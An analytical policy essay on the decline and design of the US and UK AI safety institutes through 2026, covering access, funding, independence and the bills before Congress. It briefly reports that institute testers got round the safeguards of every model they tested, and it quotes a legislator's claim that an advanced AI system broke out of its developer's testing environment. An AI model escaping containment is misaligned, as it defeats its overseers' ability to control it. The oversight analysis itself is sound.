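The UK institute had limited access to models at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let it test models before release, despite their promises at the Bletchley summit. Access improved later that year. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and published the main results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. Its experts had also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though this took much longer with some newer models.

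Developers seem to take the findings seriously. When companies release a model, they usually publish a document about its tests and risks. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute, though the US institute may have reported weaknesses that the companies kept confidential. The US institute had been useful a year earlier. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

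The UK institute is close to its own government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former AI chief from GCHQ, Britain's electronic spy agency, became its interim director. Transformer presents these links as a source of influence, and they probably are, but they would also make it awkward for the institute to publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister. Nothing suggests that ministers have suppressed such a finding, but the institute has no legal protection if they try.

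The White House caused the institute's worst setback of 2026, a 17-day loss of access. The legal powers that British ministers proposed in October would make the institute less dependent on goodwill, but an American company might still face conflicting instructions from the two governments.

Other countries quickly copied the idea. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada created institutes in 2024 or gave the work to existing bodies, and an international network of ten members met for the first time in San Francisco that November. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name as well, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, but it still publishes technical advice. Australia still used the word when it announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025.

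### Five kinds of decline

The two institutes' positions in December 2026 look like this, measured against the five things an overseer can lose.

| What can decline | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Survives without a statute, under its third official name | Survives as part of a department, under its second name |
| Money and staff | Flat annual budget, a temporary loan and no permanent director | Much better funded, with over three times the staff |
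| Access to information | Agreements with five developers, up from two, but the NSA leads classified testing of cyber skills | Good but voluntary, and interrupted for 17 days in 2026 |
| Independence | Clearly worse than in 2024 | Limited from the start, with no clear change |
| Effect on the overseen | Prompted quick fixes in 2025, but had little visible influence on the big decisions of 2026 | Developers publicly credit it with finding weaknesses |

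The last row of the American column rests mainly on one episode. In mid-2026 the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. According to Transformer, the institute tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the decisions came out of a struggle between White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little influence.

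The episode also shows that the US government can block a model. The institute can't do this itself, but its parent department can, through export controls. An overseer without that power can still matter a great deal if the people who have it rely on its findings. In this case they apparently didn't, though much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to play down a rival's role.

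Whether this counts as weakening depends on how long it lasts. The limits on publishing are six months old, and the institute has lacked a permanent director for less than five months. A new director and a few published reports could reverse much of the damage by the spring. The loss of independence will be harder to repair, because every future director will know what happened to Burns.

### Did the first US institute die?

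Lewis counted a renamed body as dead only if its location and function had also changed, and the US institute has always been part of NIST. It is less clear whether its functions have changed. In 2024 it worked on a wider range of harms, whereas it now concentrates on national security and foreign competition. But it still tests models and writes guidance for developers, and some of the same people work there, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety.

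Some members of Congress want to give the institute a legal basis, and some have discussed moving it out of NIST. If Congress moved it to another department, renamed it and gave it much stronger powers, a researcher following Lewis's rule might have to count the institute as having ended that year, even though it had just become a serious overseer.

The renaming may have saved the institute. It had no statute, and it had passed to a president from the other party, whose own party controlled both chambers of Congress. Lewis found that American agencies were most likely to disappear under those conditions. James and colleagues found that British ministers often scrap their predecessors' agencies to make their own mark, and a new name lets a politician do that more easily. In 2025 Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as the continuation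 of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group also pointed out that NIST's work on testing AI had begun in Trump's first term, which gave his officials a reason to see it as theirs.

No one can know whether the administration would have closed the institute if it had insisted on its old name. The institute kept its staff and its agreements by becoming more useful to the president, but relying on that usefulness to survive leaves it in a poor position to publish bad news.

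### Who gained when the institute lost ground?

Falling public attention can't explain the American events of 2026, because attention was rising. Bernstein's life cycle doesn't fit either, because a body founded in 2023 is too young to have reached the old-age stage. The change of president in 2025 explains the institute's first renaming and the revoked order, but not why the administration went from expanding the institute's agreements in early May to restricting its reports by early June.

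Industry capture is also a weak explanation so far. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Its reasons could be selfish, since a friendly tester that can't punish developers is convenient for them and may help keep real regulation away. But a company with those reasons would want the institute to be bigger and its approval more visible, and roughly the opposite happened.

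Zegart's view that existing security agencies resist new rivals fits better. As AI models became good at hacking, testing them became a national security matter, and the June order gave the leading roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency. The institute couldn't defend its role by pointing to a law, because Congress had never passed one. No direct evidence shows that any of these agencies asked for the halt in publishing, so this explanation is an inference from who gained.

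The institute does have defenders. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the institute publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He supported the NSA's involvement but thought the two bodies should work together. He also argued that published tests help American researchers and expose weaknesses in Chinese models. Members of Congress asked more questions in August, but the reports had not been restored by early November.

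The accidents of 2026 gave the British and US governments the kind of shock that, in Johnson's theory, leads to stronger oversight. British ministers responded by proposing a legal power to test models. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply.

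## How could an AI safety institute be built to last?

During 2026 the US institute kept its budget but lost a director, much of its freedom to publish and most of its say in the government's decisions about frontier models. The bill that has gone furthest in Congress would write the institute into law and authorize about twice as much money for it. That would make the institute harder to abolish but would do little about the losses it suffered in 2026.

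### Testing companies is different from watching spies

The intelligence committees, the surveillance court and the privacy board all oversee government agencies, whereas the AI institutes test the products of private companies. Companies are in some ways easier to oversee, because they can't classify their documents or dismiss the overseer, and a legislature can pass a law requiring access and fine those that refuse. But without such a law, a developer can stop cooperating, which an intelligence agency can't lawfully do. Legal rights of access therefore matter at least as much for an AI institute as they did for the intelligence overseers in Canada and Norway. The closest model is probably the American transport safety board, which investigates private manufacturers.

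A body that oversees spies needs protection from the government because it oversees the government. An AI institute's need is less obvious because its reports mostly concern companies, but governments also promote and buy AI. Budget slides from NIST (2026) propose raising the US institute's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, partly to speed up America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A damaging report on a leading American model would not help achieve that goal. As a buyer, the government has good reason to want honest tests, but it can get them without publishing the results, and the public loses out if it does.

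Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, should work better for AI than for intelligence agencies. Once a model is on sale, universities, rival companies and customers will find some of the flaws that an institute misses, and they can check the institute's published results. But this oversight doesn't help before release, or with models that a company uses only internally, so an institute is most useful in those cases.

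Because AI develops quickly, short interruptions in oversight are more serious. The privacy board's first period without a quorum lasted about 21 months. If a developer releases a major model every four months, a tester that stopped work for that long would miss five releases. Lawsuits are also too slow to help much. The dismissed members of the privacy board were apparently still waiting for a decision on appeal 21 months after they sued. An AI institute needs rules that make interference hard to begin, because a court order two years later can't make up for the tests the institute missed.

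Staffing is also harder for an AI institute, because it competes with companies that can pay senior researchers several times a government salary, while overseers of intelligence agencies mostly compete with other public employers for lawyers and engineers. The evidence that overseers need their own technical experts still applies, but an institute will probably have to recruit many of them from the companies it tests and will lose some back to those companies. That makes the institute more likely to share the companies' assumptions and gives politicians an easy objection to almost any well-qualified director.

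### What Congress has proposed

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led most of the work in the House. MeriTalk reported that at a hearing early in 2026, he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency and said the government needed one with a long-term mission.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would establish the institute by statute inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Under the text prepared for that vote, developers would still take part voluntarily. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director, and the bill sets no term of office and no limits on dismissal. The director could choose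 whether to publish test results, but would need a developer's consent to publish any information that developer had supplied.

The bill authorises $20 million a year but doesn't itself provide the money, because Congress still votes on the actual budget each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that currently caps what the bill can authorise. The White House's request for 2027 is $8 million more than the bill's annual figure.

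The Senate's main proposal is more modest. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in February. Under the bill, the institute's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The institute could assess AI systems, but only with public information or information that a company volunteered. The company would decide what was confidential, and only the company and the institute could see that information. Read literally, this would stop the institute from showing the NSA confidential evidence behind an alarming result.

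In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for the institute and let it charge fees to large developers and their auditors, which the director could spend without waiting for Congress to vote. The institute would license private auditors, and every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office adds that employees punished for reporting violations could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

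The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Most Democrats thought this provision was too broad. According to Transformer, their opposition left the draft with almost no chance of passing, and its sponsors began trying to pass its parts separately.

One part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, one sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, then asked for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker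 pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress passes the bill, it will be a clear case of oversight created in a crisis.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A House committee approved it in June 2026 | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 | Discussion draft, later split into separate bills | Introduced in the House in July 2026 and pending in committee |
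| Access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Public or volunteered information only | Voluntary for the institute, compulsory for licensed auditors | Compulsory for auditors of the very largest developers |
| Publication | Optional, and a developer must agree before its information comes out | Combined, anonymous information | Regular summaries of audit findings, with cuts for secrecy | Developers publish their compliance audits, with cuts for secrecy |
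| Leadership | The commerce secretary appoints a director | NIST's director is in charge | The commerce secretary appoints a director | The commerce secretary appoints an under secretary |
| Money | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | No sum in the section on the institute | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum in the sponsors' summary |
| Expiry | After five years | No date in the section on the institute | After three years | No date in the sponsors' summary |

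None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Auditors with a right to see everything

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor, who could see its unredacted records at any time. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full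 one. The developer could challenge the order in court, and Congress would receive a copy.

Under the bill described in the summary, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license auditors, a job the earlier draft had given to the US institute. The summary doesn't mention the institute. If Congress passes the newer bill as it stands, a more powerful office could again end up doing work that the institute had expected to do.

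The developers would choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. Enron's auditor also depended on fees from the company it was checking, and Congress created the audit board partly for that reason. To prevent a repeat, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require auditors to disclose their funding sources and prove that they were independent of the AI industry. It would also require the under secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether auditors were still independent.

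The threat of losing a licence gives auditors a strong reason to report problems, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable one to protect themselves. Officials who received hundreds of warnings might stop reading them closely, much as Cameron and Gordon expect an overseer to stop listening to someone who raises the alarm too often.

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes outside assessors, but to review the secret standards that the NSA uses under the June 2026 executive order. It wants the Defense Department to choose them from the research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST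 to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive new models early.

The government could adopt both ideas without a new law. But the extra review would take time, and the order allows only 30 days of early access. The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work and the NSA is part of that department. They might catch technical mistakes the NSA missed, but they would be in a weak position to contradict it in public.

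### Would a new home help?

The institute is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. Others have considered the State Department or the Pentagon. The Great American draft would have kept it in the Commerce Department but taken it out of NIST.

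The AI Security and Innovation Act allows but doesn't require the commerce secretary to study whether the institute should leave NIST. A secretary who didn't want to lose the institute could skip the study.

Each possible home for the institute has its own conflict of interest. The Pentagon buys AI and wants to use it in war, and the Energy Department works with the companies on large projects. NIST at least has a long record of careful measurement and no weapons or major industrial programmes to defend. Moving the institute out of NIST could bring more money and better access to secret intelligence, but a cabinet secretary would still choose the director and the president would still control the secretary. The White House, not NIST, removed Collin Burns and halted the reports, and it could have done both just as easily if the institute had been in the Energy Department.

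### A legal basis for the UK institute

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said a planned AI bill would make companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The bill hadn't appeared when he left the post in September 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced his own bill to create a separate AI authority, but the government hasn't supported it.

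The clause that ministers proposed in October 2026 would let the government inspect AI companies and require tests, which covers the first half of Kyle's plan. It would not by itself make the institute independent. The institute is a directorate of a department and has no separate legal existence, so ministers could use the new powers themselves, move its staff or withhold a report.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility could be a model for its AI institute. The office produces the official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is meeting its own targets for borrowing. It began in 2010 as an informal body. A statute passed the following year gave it a right to the government information it needs and barred the chancellor from appointing or dismissing its senior members without the consent of a committee of MPs. Parliament could give the head of the AI institute the same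 protection, along with a duty to publish.

No British court could strike such a law down, so Parliament has more freedom here than Congress does. But a later government with a majority could repeal the law almost as easily as Parliament passed it. Greasley and Hanretty's results are mildly encouraging, since British bodies at arm's length from ministers faced no greater risk of termination under governments whose politics differed from those of the governments that created them.

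### Which rules would have helped in 2026?

Even if Congress had passed the AI Security and Innovation Act at the end of 2025, Burns would still have lost his job after four days, because the official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them unless the law says otherwise. The halt on public reports would have been lawful, since publication would have been optional. The bill would not have stopped the White House from asking for informal reports, or the Commerce Department from deleting its announcement of new testing agreements.

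Stronger rules could have made a difference to each of these events.

| Setback in 2026 | Rule that might have helped | Likely effect | Does US law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House removed the director | Dismissal only for stated reasons | Prevented it | Doubtful inside a government department |
| The White House removed the director | Thirty days' notice to Congress, with reasons | Delayed it | Yes, but a court may not give the director the job back |
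| Officials halted public reports | A duty to publish by a fixed deadline | Prevented an open-ended halt, or gave outsiders grounds to sue | Yes |
| Officials asked staff to report informally to the White House | A duty to send the same results to Congress | Exposed any changes to the findings | Probably |
| The announcement of company agreements disappeared | A public register of agreements, required by law | Prevented a lawful deletion and exposed an unlawful one | Yes |

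Protection from dismissal is the hardest of these to get. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the heads of an independent commission, and the institute's director is a much more junior official. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court let Congress protect a lower-ranking official, a special prosecutor, from dismissal without good cause. A director who only tests and reports has less power than a prosecutor, so *Morrison* is probably the best argument for protecting one. But the reasoning in *Slaughter* starts from the president's control of everyone who exercises executive power, so it is uncertain whether courts would still follow *Morrison*. Judges would also expect Congress to write the protection clearly into the law, as the privacy board's members discovered.

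If a valid rule had made the director hard to remove, the White House would probably have checked candidates more carefully and rejected Burns before he started. The institute would have avoided an embarrassing week but still lost the director it wanted.

Congress could avoid most of the constitutional difficulty by putting a testing body in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss. The body could study models and publish results, but it couldn't enforce the law, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress can't give that job to an official it can remove. It would also depend on Congress for money, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding.

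A duty to publish looks more promising than protection from dismissal because it has fewer legal problems and addresses a more damaging setback. The law could require the institute to publish a summary of every completed test within, say, 60 days, and let the director leave out details that would help an attacker. A deadline would make it possible to show that a report was late. If officials ignored it, a court could order them to publish, because the statute would clearly require it. The case might take a year, but officials would at least have to explain the delay in public.

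The duty would have to cover the institute's own findings, not just its general guidance. The AI Security and Innovation Act's rule on developers' consent applies to information "shared with or provided to" the director. The institute produces test scores itself, but it does so by testing models that developers provide, so a company could argue that it has a veto over the scores too. The bill also exempts what companies supply from freedom of information requests, which might make the terms of testing agreements harder to obtain than they are today.

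A register of agreements would have had the smallest effect, because NIST's copy of the deleted announcement was still public. The register would be more valuable if it also had to list which models the institute had tested and when. Readers could then see that a test had happened even if officials kept the result secret.

One rule in the bill might have mattered in June 2026, when officials were deciding who should test frontier models. It requires the White House to include the institute's director in any discussions between agencies on AI policy, and it lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The director would have joined those discussions without a vote, and the president could still have taken other people's advice.

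The bill would not have covered the vacancy that followed in July, because it gives the commerce secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. Congress could require a permanent appointment within a few months, or designate a senior scientist at the institute to take over automatically. Neither would guarantee a good director, but the scientist would have more time for the job than the head of NIST, who already runs a large agency.

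### Compulsion and cooperation

Voluntary testing has given the US institute better access than critics might have expected. Developers have shared models with reduced safeguards, which are more useful to testers than the public versions. A company compelled by law might hand over only what the law lists and send every question through its lawyers.

The AI Security and Innovation Act tries to protect this openness by promising developers that no government will regulate an activity using the information they supply about it. Confidential reporting by pilots depends on a similar promise. But the promise could prevent officials from acting on the most important results. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models days after the institute had tested one of them. If the bill had been law and the test had revealed a serious danger, Anthropic could have argued that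 the department wasn't allowed to use the result.

A voluntary system also tends to give the institute an unrepresentative view of the industry, because developers with weak safeguards have more reason to refuse a test than those with strong ones. And if testing delays a release by two weeks, a company that agrees to it loses two weeks to a competitor that doesn't.

An institute can have legal powers and rarely use them. The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, but it gets most of its technical help by inviting companies to join its investigations. The companies know they could be subpoenaed if they refuse, which probably makes them more likely to accept. Britain seems to be moving towards this arrangement, since its institute already has good relations with developers and would gain a legal power as a fallback.

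### Independence and influence

An institute can be so independent that nobody in government listens to it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that he would like the US institute to be able to do what the British one does. The British institute probably owes some of its influence to its close links with the prime minister, while the US institute had fewer allies at the top of government.

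Closeness makes it harder for an institute to embarrass the people it advises, which it may need to do. It could have influence without being close to them if they had a duty to answer its findings. Congress could make the commerce secretary reply to the findings in writing, as the transport secretary must reply to the safety board within 90 days. That would be too long for AI, since a company could release a model and replace it in that time. A better deadline would be before the model's release, or within two weeks if it is already on sale.

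The AI Security and Innovation Act includes no such duty. It does require an annual report to Congress on the institute's budget, goals and staffing gaps. The report would help Congress notice if the institute was slowly losing staff, but it would arrive much too late to affect a decision about any particular model.

### How much should the law fix in advance?

A vague or very long mandate lets a hostile director change an institute's work without breaking any rules. The Great American draft lists 27 duties for the institute, which include testing American and foreign models, but also choosing which occupations need AI training and studying how AI could help catch fraud. A director who wanted to avoid testing American models could fill several years with the rest of the list. A short list of tasks that the institute must do every year would make such a change easier to notice.

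Technical definitions have the opposite problem of going out of date. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The under secretary would review the threshold every two years but could only raise it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and better methods halve the requirement each year. In two years, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the law would not cover it. The sponsors presumably wanted to keep the government from extending the rules to small companies. If so, a limit based on company size would do that with less risk of missing dangerous models.

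The AI Security and Innovation Act handles this better. Under it, the institute's director defines "covered frontier system" based on what a system can do and updates the definition as needed. The director could define the category too narrowly, but the definition has to be public, so outsiders could object.

### The case for staying small, voluntary or temporary

Some people want an institute to do much less. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, supports writing the US institute into law but told Congress that it should concentrate on technical standards, which NIST is good at. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence in September 2026, along with a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create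 Dept. of AI* (2026)).

Kratsios's argument is reasonable, because a body that writes useful standards makes few enemies, and companies and other agencies come to rely on its work. Standards also last longer than a test of one model. But standards for testing are likely to be better if the people who write them also test frontier models, and someone in government still has to do the tests. If the institute stops testing, the NSA will probably take over the work, and it publishes much less.

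The best argument against compulsory powers is that an administration quarrelling with one company, as the White House did with Anthropic in 2026, could use a power to inspect or block models to punish that company and spare its rivals. The voluntary system limits this danger because a company treated unfairly can leave. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring written reasons, setting short time limits and allowing appeals to the courts, but a 45-day ban could do a lot of commercial damage before a judge ruled on it.

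Staying small does little to protect an institute. The Office of Technology Assessment was small and still an easy target. A small institute also can't keep up as models become harder to test, so its results will become less useful to the people who might defend it.

The case for a temporary institute is that nobody knows what AI testing will involve in five years. Romano would want Congress to reconsider a law passed during a crisis, and an expiry date forces it to. But her argument is mainly about rules that impose costs on companies. An institute that only tests and reports imposes few such costs, so a badly designed one does less harm before Congress corrects it.

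If Congress deadlocks, a statute with an expiry date also lapses, whereas an ordinary one stays in force. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 even though the intelligence agencies and the leading intelligence hawks in both parties wanted to keep it, and an AI institute would have far less powerful supporters. The Commerce Department could keep the institute running without a statute, as it does now, but only if the administration wanted to. Congress could get most of the benefit of an expiry date by requiring an independent review every three years and leaving the institute in place while it considered the results.
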